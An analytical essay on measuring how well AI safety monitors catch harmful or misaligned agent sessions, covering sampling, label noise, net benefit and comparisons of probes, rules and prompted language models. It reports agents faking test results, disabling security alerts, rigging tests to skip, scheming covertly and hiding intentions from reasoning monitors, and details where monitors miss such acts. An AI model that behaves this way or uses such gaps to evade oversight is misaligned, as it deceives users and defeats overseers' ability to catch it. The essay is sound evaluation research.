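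The same applies to averages over benchmarks. The Ant Group team compared monitors on eight collections of labelled responses. GraniteGuardian's F1 averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.29 on one collection to 0.89 on another. Part of that range may come from differences in the share of harmful responses, which affects F1.

Reporting recall separately for each type requires more cases. Two flags in ten sabotage sessions give a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%, so the company can't tell whether its monitor misses nearly all sabotage or only half. With 20 flags in 100 sessions, the interval would run from 13% to 29%. Small groups can also make recall for some types look low by chance. If there were ten types, each with a true recall of 80% and ten test sessions, there would be a 72% chance that at least one type showed a recall of 60% or lower. The number of test cases for each type should therefore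 reflect how much damage a miss would do, even if that type is rare in the traffic.

### Where benign cases come from

The choice of benign sessions affects the false-positive rate just as strongly. Ordinary chat, school mathematics and simple programming tasks are easy to collect and rarely look harmful. The prompted monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate of 0.3% on short coding prompts and 14.09% on hard negatives about security. If such hard negatives made up 5% of the company's benign sessions and the other 95% were like the coding prompts, the false-positive rate would be

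0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 14.09% = 0.99%

If the company had tested only on coding prompts, it would have expected about 300 false alarms a week. It would actually get nearly 1,000, 71% of them from the 5% of sessions that resemble attacks. Most would affect users who do security work, and an average over all users would not show this either.

A test on hard negatives alone would instead predict too many false alarms, about 14,000 a week. Hard negatives show which harmless work the monitor confuses with attacks. To estimate how many flags reviewers will face, the company needs a random sample of its own traffic, or at least needs to know what share of that traffic is hard negatives.

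Benign collections may also contain harmful items. For SingProbe, its own activation-based monitor, the Ant Group team measured false positives on five public datasets: two of mathematics problems, one of short programming tasks, one of elementary science questions and one of general instructions. The version built on the Ling-3.0-flash model flagged 0.08% of the queries and 0.01% of the responses. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the team cautions that nobody has checked these datasets exhaustively and that they may contain a few unsafe queries or responses. The figures are therefore apparent false-positive rates, which count every flag as an error. If a share u of the supposedly benign items is harmful, the monitor's recall on those is r, and its true false-positive rate is f, then

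apparent false-positive rate = (1 − u) × f + u × r

If one query in a thousand were harmful and the monitor caught 80% of those, its apparent false-positive rate would be 0.08% even if it never flagged a benign query. Contamination can therefore make a monitor look worse than it is. Easy datasets have the opposite effect, which is probably larger for SingProbe because few mathematics problems resemble harmful requests. Rates also vary among easy datasets. Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B, another monitor in the comparison, flagged none of the mathematics problems but 2.86% of the science questions.

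Contamination matters more at strict thresholds. When the company flags only its highest score band, it flags 100 sessions a week, of which 50 are harmful. If it treats all its traffic as benign, it counts those 50 as false positives and measures a false-positive rate of 0.1%, twice the true rate. At the usual threshold, the same assumption gives 1.08% instead of 1%, which hardly matters.

### Harm that nobody reviews

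Live traffic contains the harmful sessions that matter, but reviewers usually read only what the monitor flags. They then find only harmful sessions that the monitor caught, so recall calculated from their findings is always 100%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a test's own result determines which cases someone checks. It can be less obvious when the company learns of some missed sessions in another way. Suppose the company's monitor catches 80 harmful sessions and misses 20, and users report five of the missed ones. The company then knows of 85 harmful sessions and may conclude that its recall is 80 / 85, or 94%, when it is actually 80%.

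The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026, a random 5% of the traffic that the activation probes let through still goes to the model-based reviewer, which looks for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. NDTV Profit reports that if the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person.

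According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes the 5% sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample is useful only for estimating how much harm the probes miss, and the estimate includes only harm that the reviewer recognises. If the reviewer recognises half of the harmful sessions in the sample, the estimate will be half the true number.

For training runs and internal Codex traffic that skip the probes, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. The 5% sample does not measure what the reviewer misses in these cases. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system, and those audits could provide that information.

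### Estimating recall from a 5% sample

Suppose the company's reviewers check every flag and find that 80 were correct. They also review a random 5% of the 98,921 unflagged sessions, or 4,946 sessions, and find one that is harmful. Each sampled session represents 20 unflagged sessions, so the company estimates that the monitor missed about 20 harmful sessions and that its recall is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%.

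This happens to be right, but the sample is too small to show it. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one case in 4,946 runs from about 0.0005% to 0.11%. Multiplying by 98,921 gives between 0.5 and 111 missed sessions, so recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%. The next table shows what the company could have concluded from other samples from the same week.

| Harmful sessions found in the sample | Probability if 20 were missed | Estimated misses | 95% interval for misses | Implied recall |
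|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 0 to 74 | 52% to 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 0.5 to 111 | 42% to 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 5 to 144 | 36% to 94% |
| 3 | 6% | 60 | 12 to 175 | 31% to 87% |

In more than a third of weeks, the sample will contain no harmful sessions, which could be mistaken for evidence of perfect recall. Pooling weeks helps. If ten weeks of samples contained a total of ten harmful sessions, the interval would be about 10 to 37 misses a week, or a recall between 69% and 89%, provided that the monitor, the watched model and the users had stayed much the same. But the company's reviewers would need five weeks to read each week's sample, so the company would have to hand most of the work to an automated reviewer, as OpenAI does.

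A company can find more missed sessions by looking where they are likely to be. OpenAI's LASER method does this by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out data worth evaluating. In the running example, 15 of the 20 missed sessions are among the 4,011 in the middle score band, and the other five are among the 94,910 in the low band. With the same 4,946 reviews, the company could read the whole middle band and 935 sessions from the low band. It would then find all 15 misses in the middle band, instead of about one miss in total.

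The 15 are valuable for improving the monitor, but this sample gives a weaker guarantee about recall. Even if the company finds no harmful sessions among the 935 low-scoring ones it reads, it could have missed up to about 374 in that band, so recall could be as low as 17%. Each harmful session found there would count as about 100, because the company read only about one in 100 low-scoring sessions. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour may well score low, so a developer who wants to limit unknown misses has to put much of its effort into sessions that look harmless.

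Recall can also be estimated using a second source of detections. OpenAI has used reasoning models to find misaligned behaviour from users' reactions, including cases where the users did not realise anything was wrong. Suppose such a method finds 25 harmful sessions in the company's traffic, and the monitor had flagged 20 of them. The estimated recall is 20 / 25, or 80%, with an interval from 61% to 91%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals in a second catch they had already marked in the first.

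The calculation assumes that the two methods find harmful sessions independently of each other. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the recall estimate is too high. User reactions also do little to reveal misuse, since someone who gets the help they wanted with an attack has no reason to object.

### Errors in the labels

The estimate from the 5% sample also depends on reviewers making no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of the sample's 4,945 benign sessions as harmful, they would add about 49 false cases to the one real one. The company would then estimate about 1,000 missed sessions and a recall of about 8%. A 1% error rate would be excellent in most labelling work, but it makes the result useless here because almost everything in the sample is benign.

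Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and they often apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. Let p be the share of sessions that reviewers mark as harmful and π the true share. Let Se be the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions they mark as harmful, and Sp their specificity, the share of benign sessions they mark as benign. The marked sessions are the harmful ones that reviewers recognise plus the benign ones that they get wrong:

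p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, reviewers would mark about 50.35 of the 4,946 sessions on average, or 1.018%. The corrected share is 0.00018 / 0.89, or 0.02%, which again gives 20 missed sessions.

In practice the company would not know the specificity this precisely. If it believed specificity was 99.1%, it would estimate 131 missed sessions, and if it believed 98.9%, the estimate would be below zero. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 benign sessions with reliable labels. Even if the company knew both error rates perfectly, chance variation in the number of false marks would leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 310 missed sessions.

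Having a second person read the 50 marked sessions is far more effective. If the second reader also errs on 1% of benign sessions, independently of the first, an average of only about 0.5 false cases will remain. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a session that looks suspicious to one reader will often look suspicious to another. The second reader should therefore have more time and better evidence, such as the network logs that OpenAI's last automated layer uses.

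The correction works much better when harm is common, as it often is in test sets that a language-model judge labels. Suppose the judge marks 120 of 1,000 test runs as harmful. Experts have separately labelled 200 harmful and 200 benign runs, on which the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 8.2%, about a third lower than the judge's 12%.

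The uncertainty has to include the expert-labelled runs, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If n is the number of runs the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and benign runs the experts labelled, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

This gives a 95% interval from about 4% to 12%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would have given about 6% to 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 benign runs, so labelling more benign runs would narrow the interval more than applying the judge to another thousand runs.

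The correction also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both sets. A specificity of 95% on ordinary runs does not carry over to hard negatives. Correcting the average error rate also doesn't fix individual labels, which matters when developers use them to train or test a monitor. In FineHarm, a language model labelled whole sentences, and the dataset's builders then counted every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful. The Ant Group team inspected these labels by hand and found substantial noise. Wrong labels among the positives can also make a monitor look worse than it is. If 10% of the supposedly harmful test sessions are really benign, a monitor with a true recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 1% will have a measured recall of about 80%.

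### Deception and intent

Labels are hardest to assign when the definition of harm includes intent. Suppose an agent reports that all tests pass when two of them failed. It may have meant to deceive the user, misread the output, or lost track of the failures in a long session, and the final message would be the same in each case. In its December 2026 post, OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it interpreted this as covering monitoring notifications too. The action was dangerous but came from a misunderstanding, so whether a monitor should get credit for flagging it as misaligned depends on whether the definition requires intent.

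OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measured "covert actions" as a proxy for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The study defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. After training against scheming, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for the o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Covert actions are narrower than scheming and easier to observe, but deciding whether one was deliberate still requires a judgement about intent. OpenAI notes that the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning, and may have been affected by models' growing ability to recognise tests.

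This dependence is a particular problem for chain-of-thought monitors, because the labels and the monitor then rely on the same text. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 runs and reveals its intention in its reasoning in 60 of them. If labellers go by the reasoning, they will mark only those 60 as deceptive. A monitor that flags 57 of the 60 and none of the other 40 will have measured recall of 95% and true recall of 57%. The gap would grow if models revealed less in their reasoning. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

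Developers can avoid judging intent by labelling only what they can check, such as whether the agent's report contradicts the test log. This makes the labels more reliable, but the recall figure then covers all false reports, including honest mistakes. Since a false report can do damage whatever the reason for it, this is often enough for a company that only wants to know which reports to distrust, but not for a developer who needs to know whether a model is scheming.

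An experiment can separate the two without knowing the model's intent. Suppose the company runs the same tasks 1,000 times with a strong incentive to report success and 1,000 times without it. The agent makes 300 false reports with the incentive and 100 without, so the incentive accounts for about 200 of the 300. The monitor flags 210 of the false reports in the first set and 60 in the second. Its recall on the reports that the incentive caused is (210 − 60) / (300 − 100), or 75%, compared with 60% on the others. This assumes that the incentive only adds false reports and does not change how easily the monitor catches the rest. The experiment cannot identify which 200 of the 300 reports the incentive caused, so it provides a recall figure for the group but no labels for single sessions.

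## What a monitor should be compared with

A recall of 80% at a false-positive rate of 1% may be good or poor, depending on what the company could have achieved by other means. A baseline is an alternative way of handling the same sessions, and evaluators use each baseline to answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | Are the hits worth the false alarms? |
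| Flagging everything | Does the monitor save enough reviewing to justify its misses? |
| Random review at the same budget | Do the flags carry any information about harm? |
| Static rules | Does the monitor beat a list of forbidden actions? |
| Simple text classifier | Does it detect more than telltale words? |
| Prompted language model | Does it beat a general-purpose model that needs no training data? |
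| The monitor now in use | Should the company switch? |

### No monitoring, flagging everything and random review

Without monitoring, recall is 0%, so any monitor that catches even one harmful session improves on it. Flagging every session gives a recall of 100%, which no monitor can exceed. These two baselines are therefore useful only when the comparison also counts false alarms.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions takes reviewers as much work as reviewing the same number flagged by the monitor. The company's monitor flags 1,079 sessions a week, 80 of them harmful. A random 1,079 of the 100,000 sessions would contain about one harmful session on average, and none in about a third of weeks. On average, a random review's recall and false-positive rate both equal the share of sessions it covers, so a monitor does better than chance only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false-positive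 rate. This is an easy standard to meet, since a monitor with 5% recall and a 1% false-positive rate meets it but still misses 95 of the 100 harmful sessions.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, puts hits and false alarms on one scale. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to judge whether acting on a prediction leaves patients better off. Let R be the number of false alarms that an operator will accept for one hit. Then

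net benefit = hits − false alarms / R

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) divides both counts by the number of cases and derives R from a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so R is 9. In general, R = (1 − p) / p for threshold probability p.

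The next table gives the weekly net benefit for the company, in hits.

| Policy | Hits | False alarms | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 99,900 | −9,890 | −899 | 0.1 |
| Random review of 1,079 | 1.1 | 1,078 | −107 | −9.7 | 0.0 |
| The company's monitor | 80 | 999 | −19.9 | 70.0 | 79.0 |

The monitor is worth as much as finding 70 harmful sessions with no false alarms if the operator is willing to read 100 false alarms for each hit. An operator willing to read only 10 is better off without it. With 999 false alarms and 80 hits, the break-even point is about 12.5 false alarms per hit. Since a monitor can have a lower net benefit than no monitoring, "better than no monitoring" is a substantive claim.

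Random review is never the best policy by this measure. Its net benefit is about 1% of that of flagging everything, so it does a little harm when flagging everything does harm, and helps far less when flagging everything helps. The reason to use random review is that it shows what the monitor misses, which net benefit does not measure.

Flagging everything is a serious option when sessions are few and misses are grave. Suppose the company's agents also make 50 changes a week to its live systems, one of them harmful. If a miss is more than about 240 times as bad as an unnecessary review, having a person check all 50 is better than using a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. For the 100,000 ordinary sessions, a miss would have to be more than about 4,900 times as bad. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man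 at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, a classifier likewise counts as adding value only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

An operator seldom knows R exactly, so Vickers and colleagues advise fixing a reasonable range before looking at the results, then checking whether one policy is best throughout it. R plays the same role as the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, so the present threshold is the company's best option for any R between about 32 and 266. If the company's range is 50 to 200 false alarms per hit, it can keep that threshold. If the best policy had changed within the range, the company would have had to narrow the range before choosing.

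Net benefit is easier to measure than recall in live use because it depends only on hits and false alarms, which reviewers can count by reading the flagged sessions. The company can therefore show that its monitor is better than no monitor without knowing how many harmful sessions it misses, but it does need that number to compare the monitor with flagging everything.

### Static rules

A list of forbidden actions takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it raised an alarm. But many suspicious-looking actions are also part of ordinary work. In 2026, a practitioner who had built a monitor for AI agents reported how well rules about single actions, such as writing to a system directory or using administrator rights, separated harmful sessions from matching benign ones. With these rules, the monitor stopped 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the benign ones. Blocking 48.8%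 of all sessions at random would be expected to stop 48.8% of the harmful ones, so the rules did only 1.2 percentage points better than chance.

After the practitioner trimmed the rules, the monitor stopped 4.7% of benign sessions, down from 48.8%, but only 9.1% of harmful ones. Its advantage over chance, the percentage of harmful sessions stopped minus the percentage of benign sessions stopped, grew from 1.2 points to 4.4, a much smaller improvement than the false-positive rates alone suggest. The rules might flag less of ordinary traffic, because the benign sessions were counterparts of the harmful ones. *StepShield*'s rules, with 86% recall and a 78% false-positive rate, were also close to chance.

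Rules are a strong baseline when the harm consists of one recognisable act that legitimate work almost never requires, such as opening a decoy password file that no task refers to. A rule that flags this act will have few false alarms, so a more expensive monitor is justified only if it catches something the rule misses. Rules are weak when an agent can reach the same end in many ways. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a model planned to add a few lines to a configuration file that would make the programming tests skip themselves. A rule that flagged only edits to the tests would have missed this.

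### Simple text classifiers

The next baseline learns from examples but uses only which words occur. A common version, TF-IDF with logistic regression, counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, and learns how strongly each word predicts harm. If a monitor barely beats it, either the monitor also relies on vocabulary or the test set is so easy that vocabulary is enough.

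The comparison matters most for activation probes, because their appeal is that a model's internal states may contain more than its text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a measure:

added information = probe's best score − score of the stronger baseline

One baseline always predicts the more common class, and the other is a classifier that reads only the prompt. Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's slightly overstates the probe's advantage if the probe's score is the highest from several layers, because the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by chance.

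*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that separate malicious from benign prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, reached between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The similar accuracy does not by itself prove that the probes rely only on words, because each test combined one malicious collection with one benign collection, and two collections written for different purposes are easy to tell apart in many ways.

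Their other experiments are stronger evidence. They had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers had the same harmless content paraphrased, that rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had caused the errors. Accuracy also fell sharply on new collections of malicious prompts, from 99.4% to less than 1% for a probe on Llama-3.1-70B.

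A harder test can show whether a probe uses more than the wording of a prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words occur in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. Each probe classified a type of prompt that was not in its training data. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. The probes evidently used information beyond the wording, but they still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

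In other studies, monitors often score only slightly higher than simple text classifiers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies models that tell users what they want to hear. Its word-count classifier scored 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe on one model and 0.03 to 0.08 below it on another. The gap can also be small for fine-tuned classifiers. *Baszta* (2026) compares a safety classifier built on a Polish language model with a baseline that uses word and character counts. On familiar data, the average score over categories was 0.911 for the classifier and 0.868 for the baseline. On an independent collection, the scores were 0.496 and 0.462. Another safety classifier scored 0.619 on that collection, so higher scores were possible from the same text.

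A text classifier that does nearly as well as the monitor may be the better purchase, since it doesn't need access to the watched model's internals. But attackers can easily evade it once they learn which words to avoid, so the company should include reworded attacks in the comparison before it decides.

### Prompted language models and the Gemini study

A prompted language model needs no labelled training data and handles unfamiliar cases better than most small classifiers, but it is expensive to run. The fullest comparison of prompted models with probes is the January 2026 Gemini study of cyberattack requests by Kramár and colleagues. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro as language-model baselines and gave all three the same instructions.

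The simplest probe in the study computes a linear score for each token and averages the scores. This works badly for an attack inside a very long prompt, because harmless tokens dilute the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it still fails on long prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short harmful passage can determine the result. However, using a maximum gives a long benign prompt more chances to score high. One probe that took the highest single-token scores missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

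To rank the monitors, the study combines nine error rates into a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on each of two collections of ordinary prompts, 5 for misses on each of five collections of attacks, and 2 for false alarms on each of two collections of hard negatives. Ordinary prompts count most because real attacks are very rare. A one-point rise in false alarms on all ordinary prompts counts as much as a four-point rise in misses on all attacks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this makes a miss about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

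| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, short hard negatives | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in long prompts | Published weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
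| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The selected probe beat the older probes and the smallest language model but not Flash or Pro. According to the paper's text, another new probe outperforms all the language models, but the reported results put that probe at 2.50%, behind both Flash and Pro.

The published scores do not match the stated weight of 5 for misses, but they follow from the printed error rates if that weight is 2. With a weight of 5, Flash would still lead, at about 3.1% compared with 4.2% for the selected probe. An appendix repeats the comparison with less weight on misses, and the selected probe wins, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash. Those scores correspond to a weight of 0.4, although the stated weight is 1. With a weight of 1, the two would be almost level, at about 1.65%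 and 1.60%.

The order also changed because the researchers could set new thresholds for the probes when the error weights changed, whereas the language models returned only a verdict, so their error rates stayed the same. Kramár and colleagues had tried eight other prompts. None was better than the original on both kinds of error, but some traded false alarms for misses, so choosing a different prompt for each set of weights would have given the language models something like a threshold.

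The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. The paper gives the share of cases sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Either share would fit the cost only if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. Sending more cases to Flash eventually raised the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Pairing the probe with Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every cost, even though the estimates left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

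The error bars do not show which monitor is better. A probe's interval shows how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions from random starting points and kept the best, while a language model's interval shows the sampling error from a limited number of test prompts. The probes' intervals leave out that sampling error, which is substantial. On the 812 ordinary long prompts, Flash raised six false alarms and the selected probe raised ten. That difference of four accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.6 points between their published scores. Chance variation in the probe's ten false alarms alone gives its weighted error a margin of about 0.3 points.

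The study supports using probes as a low-compute first stage, and Google has put probes into production for Gemini. The study's evidence for ranking the best probes above or below the best language models is weaker.

### Access to the agent's reasoning

Two language-model monitors can also differ in what they read. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught many cases of cheating that an action-only monitor missed, and the reverse hardly ever happened. The published chart shows only cases that at least one monitor caught, so it gives neither monitor's recall. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as tasks get larger, because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find unless the model has written down its plan.

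Access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor more on some tasks than on others. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests small models that pass each text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse overall than those that saw reasoning, but for one model the action-only monitors scored 96% on legal judgements and 4% on safety tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines models that received misleading hints. A monitor that reads only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its reasoning. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, the model acknowledged the influence in neither its reasoning nor its answer, so access to the reasoning would not have helped.

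An action-only monitor is still a useful baseline because an agent's reasoning may become unavailable or misleading. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) kept action-only monitoring as its main setting for this reason, even though it found that seeing the reasoning helped when an agent revealed a hidden task there but not in its tool calls. A developer who reports recall both with and without the reasoning shows how much recall would be lost if the model stopped writing down its intentions.

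### The monitor now in use

A company that already has a monitor must decide whether to replace it, and old labels can bias that decision. Suppose 100 harmful sessions occur in a week, and the company's archive includes only the 80 that its present monitor caught. A new monitor flags 72 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 that the present one missed, so its true recall is 87%, compared with 80% for the present monitor. On the archive, however, the present monitor's recall is 100% and the new one's is 90%, because the archive leaves out the harmful sessions that the present monitor missed. This is called verification bias.

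The company can avoid this by running the new monitor silently on the same traffic and reading the sessions on which the two monitors disagree. Sessions that both flag, or that neither flags, don't affect the difference between them. Suppose each monitor raises 999 false alarms, 600 of them on the same sessions. Reviewers already read everything the present monitor flags, so the extra work is the 414 sessions that only the new monitor flags, 15 of which are harmful. The present monitor alone catches 8 harmful sessions, so the new monitor catches seven more overall. Because the two raise the same number of false alarms, the new monitor has the higher net benefit whatever R is. The company would still need a significance test to judge whether a gain of seven could be due to chance.

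Reading the sessions on which the two monitors disagree also shows whether to keep both. Together they would catch 95 harmful sessions and raise 1,398 false alarms. That is eight more harmful sessions than the new monitor catches alone, with 399 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra harmful session caught. An operator who accepts 100 should want both monitors, but the reviewers could not read all 1,493 flags without extra staff.

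### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison of two methods is fair if they have the same false-positive rate, use the same information, decide at the same moment and are tuned with the same effort. If cost affects the choice between them, it has to be equal too, or the evaluation has to account for the difference.

An evaluator can easily set monitors with thresholds to the same false-positive rate. If a monitor only answers yes or no, the evaluator can still lower its rate by keeping a random share of its flags. The practitioner's trimmed rules had 9.1% recall at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Keeping 21% of their flags would reduce recall to about 1.9% and the false-positive rate to about 1%, so another monitor with a 1% false-positive rate should have recall above 1.9%. This method is only for evaluation, because random decisions in deployment would help attackers, who could repeat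 a request until it got through.

One monitor can outperform another because it has access to more information, even if its method is no better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods and used them on agents with hidden side tasks. In one test environment, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest action-only text monitor. In another, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt (its standing instructions), while the probes read internal states, which can carry traces of those instructions. The researchers withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less reliable in future models. They also left out some stronger commercial models, such as Opus 5.5, that blocked too many of the requests. The results show that probes can compete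 with the text monitors available under these restrictions, but they don't establish a general advantage for probes.

A monitor that decides later in a session has more evidence. Suppose one monitor reads finished sessions and catches 80% of the harmful ones, while another decides before each action and catches 60%. If the harmful action does irreversible damage within seconds, the first monitor prevents none of it. To compare the two, an evaluator should cut each transcript at the point where the earlier monitor has to decide and give both monitors only the text up to that point. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this by letting each text monitor read only up to the step it was scoring.

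Tuning effort is harder to equalise. In a side experiment on 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, although earlier researchers had reached 0.944 with a linear method. They attributed the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Their best new designs reached 0.975, which beat the badly tuned baseline by 0.161 and the well-tuned one by 0.031. They rightly used the stronger baseline as their reference. In the cyberattack test, training the old attention probe on long prompts cut its weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%, lower than the selected probe's. That training took 22 times the resources, so the selected probe's real advantage was that it did not need long training prompts.

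Tuning also includes the number of attempts. An automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs, while the language models got nine prompts. An evaluation should report these counts for both the baseline and the new method, along with any selection among random starting points.

Net benefit can include the cost of running a monitor, through a deduction that Vickers and colleagues call test harm. The operator decides the most cases it would put through a perfect test to find one true case, and the reciprocal of that number is the harm per case. Suppose a prompted language model would catch 90 of the company's harmful sessions with the same 999 false alarms. At R = 100, its net benefit is 80, compared with 70 for the present monitor. If the company would pay to run the language model on at most 5,000 sessions for each harmful one found, the test harm for 100,000 sessions is 20 hits, which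 reduces the net benefit to 60. The present monitor is then the better choice if its own test harm is less than 10 hits.

One objection is that monitors cannot always be compared at both equal cost and equal information. Suppose a language model costs 10,000 times as much per session as a probe. For the cost of running the probe on 100,000 sessions, a developer could run the language model on only ten. Those ten would almost certainly include no harmful session, so the comparison would show nothing about how well the language model recognises harm. To equalise the information, the developer could rerun the watched model on exactly the text that the language-model monitor sees and apply the probe to the resulting internal states. But the probe is cheap only because it uses states that the watched model has already computed, and a second run could cost about as much as the language-model monitor.

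The objection is correct, and evaluators can address it by deciding which question the comparison should answer. A researcher who claims that probes recognise harm better than text monitors has to give both the same information, but can ignore what they cost to run. A company choosing what to deploy should let each monitor use whatever it would have in practice, then compare recall at the same false-positive rate for several budgets. The company's comparison can include cascades, which often remove the need to choose between a probe and a language model.

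## Testing one difference and many differences at once

A developer choosing between two monitors has to judge whether the better result could be due to chance. Suppose the developer runs a new monitor and an old one on the same 200 harmful transcripts. The new one flags 160 and the old one 140, so their measured recalls are 80% and 70%.

| | Old monitor flags | Old monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
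| **New monitor flags** | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| **New monitor misses** | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

### One difference

McNemar's test uses only the 48 transcripts on which the monitors disagree. If the monitors are equally good, each of these is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is twice the probability of 14 or fewer heads in 48 tosses:

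p = 2 × Σ C(48, j) / 2⁴⁸, summed over j from 0 to 14, which is 0.0055

An evaluator who treated the results as two separate samples of 200 would get a p-value of about 0.02. That calculation assumes that the two monitors' catches are independent. If they were, the new monitor would catch about 48 transcripts that the old one missed, and the old one would catch about 28 that the new one missed. The same lead of 20 would then come from 76 disagreements instead of 48, so it could more easily be due to chance. If the new monitor caught everything the old one did and 20 more, the paired p-value would be about two in a million.

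Comparing the two confidence intervals by eye is even less reliable. The Wilson interval for the new monitor runs from 73.9% to 85.0% and that for the old one from 63.3% to 75.9%. They overlap, although the difference is clearly significant. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

Two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is more than significance requires unless the two sets of results are perfectly negatively correlated. Intervals that don't overlap therefore establish a difference, but overlapping intervals don't settle whether there is one. Here the correlation is 0.38 and the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 points.

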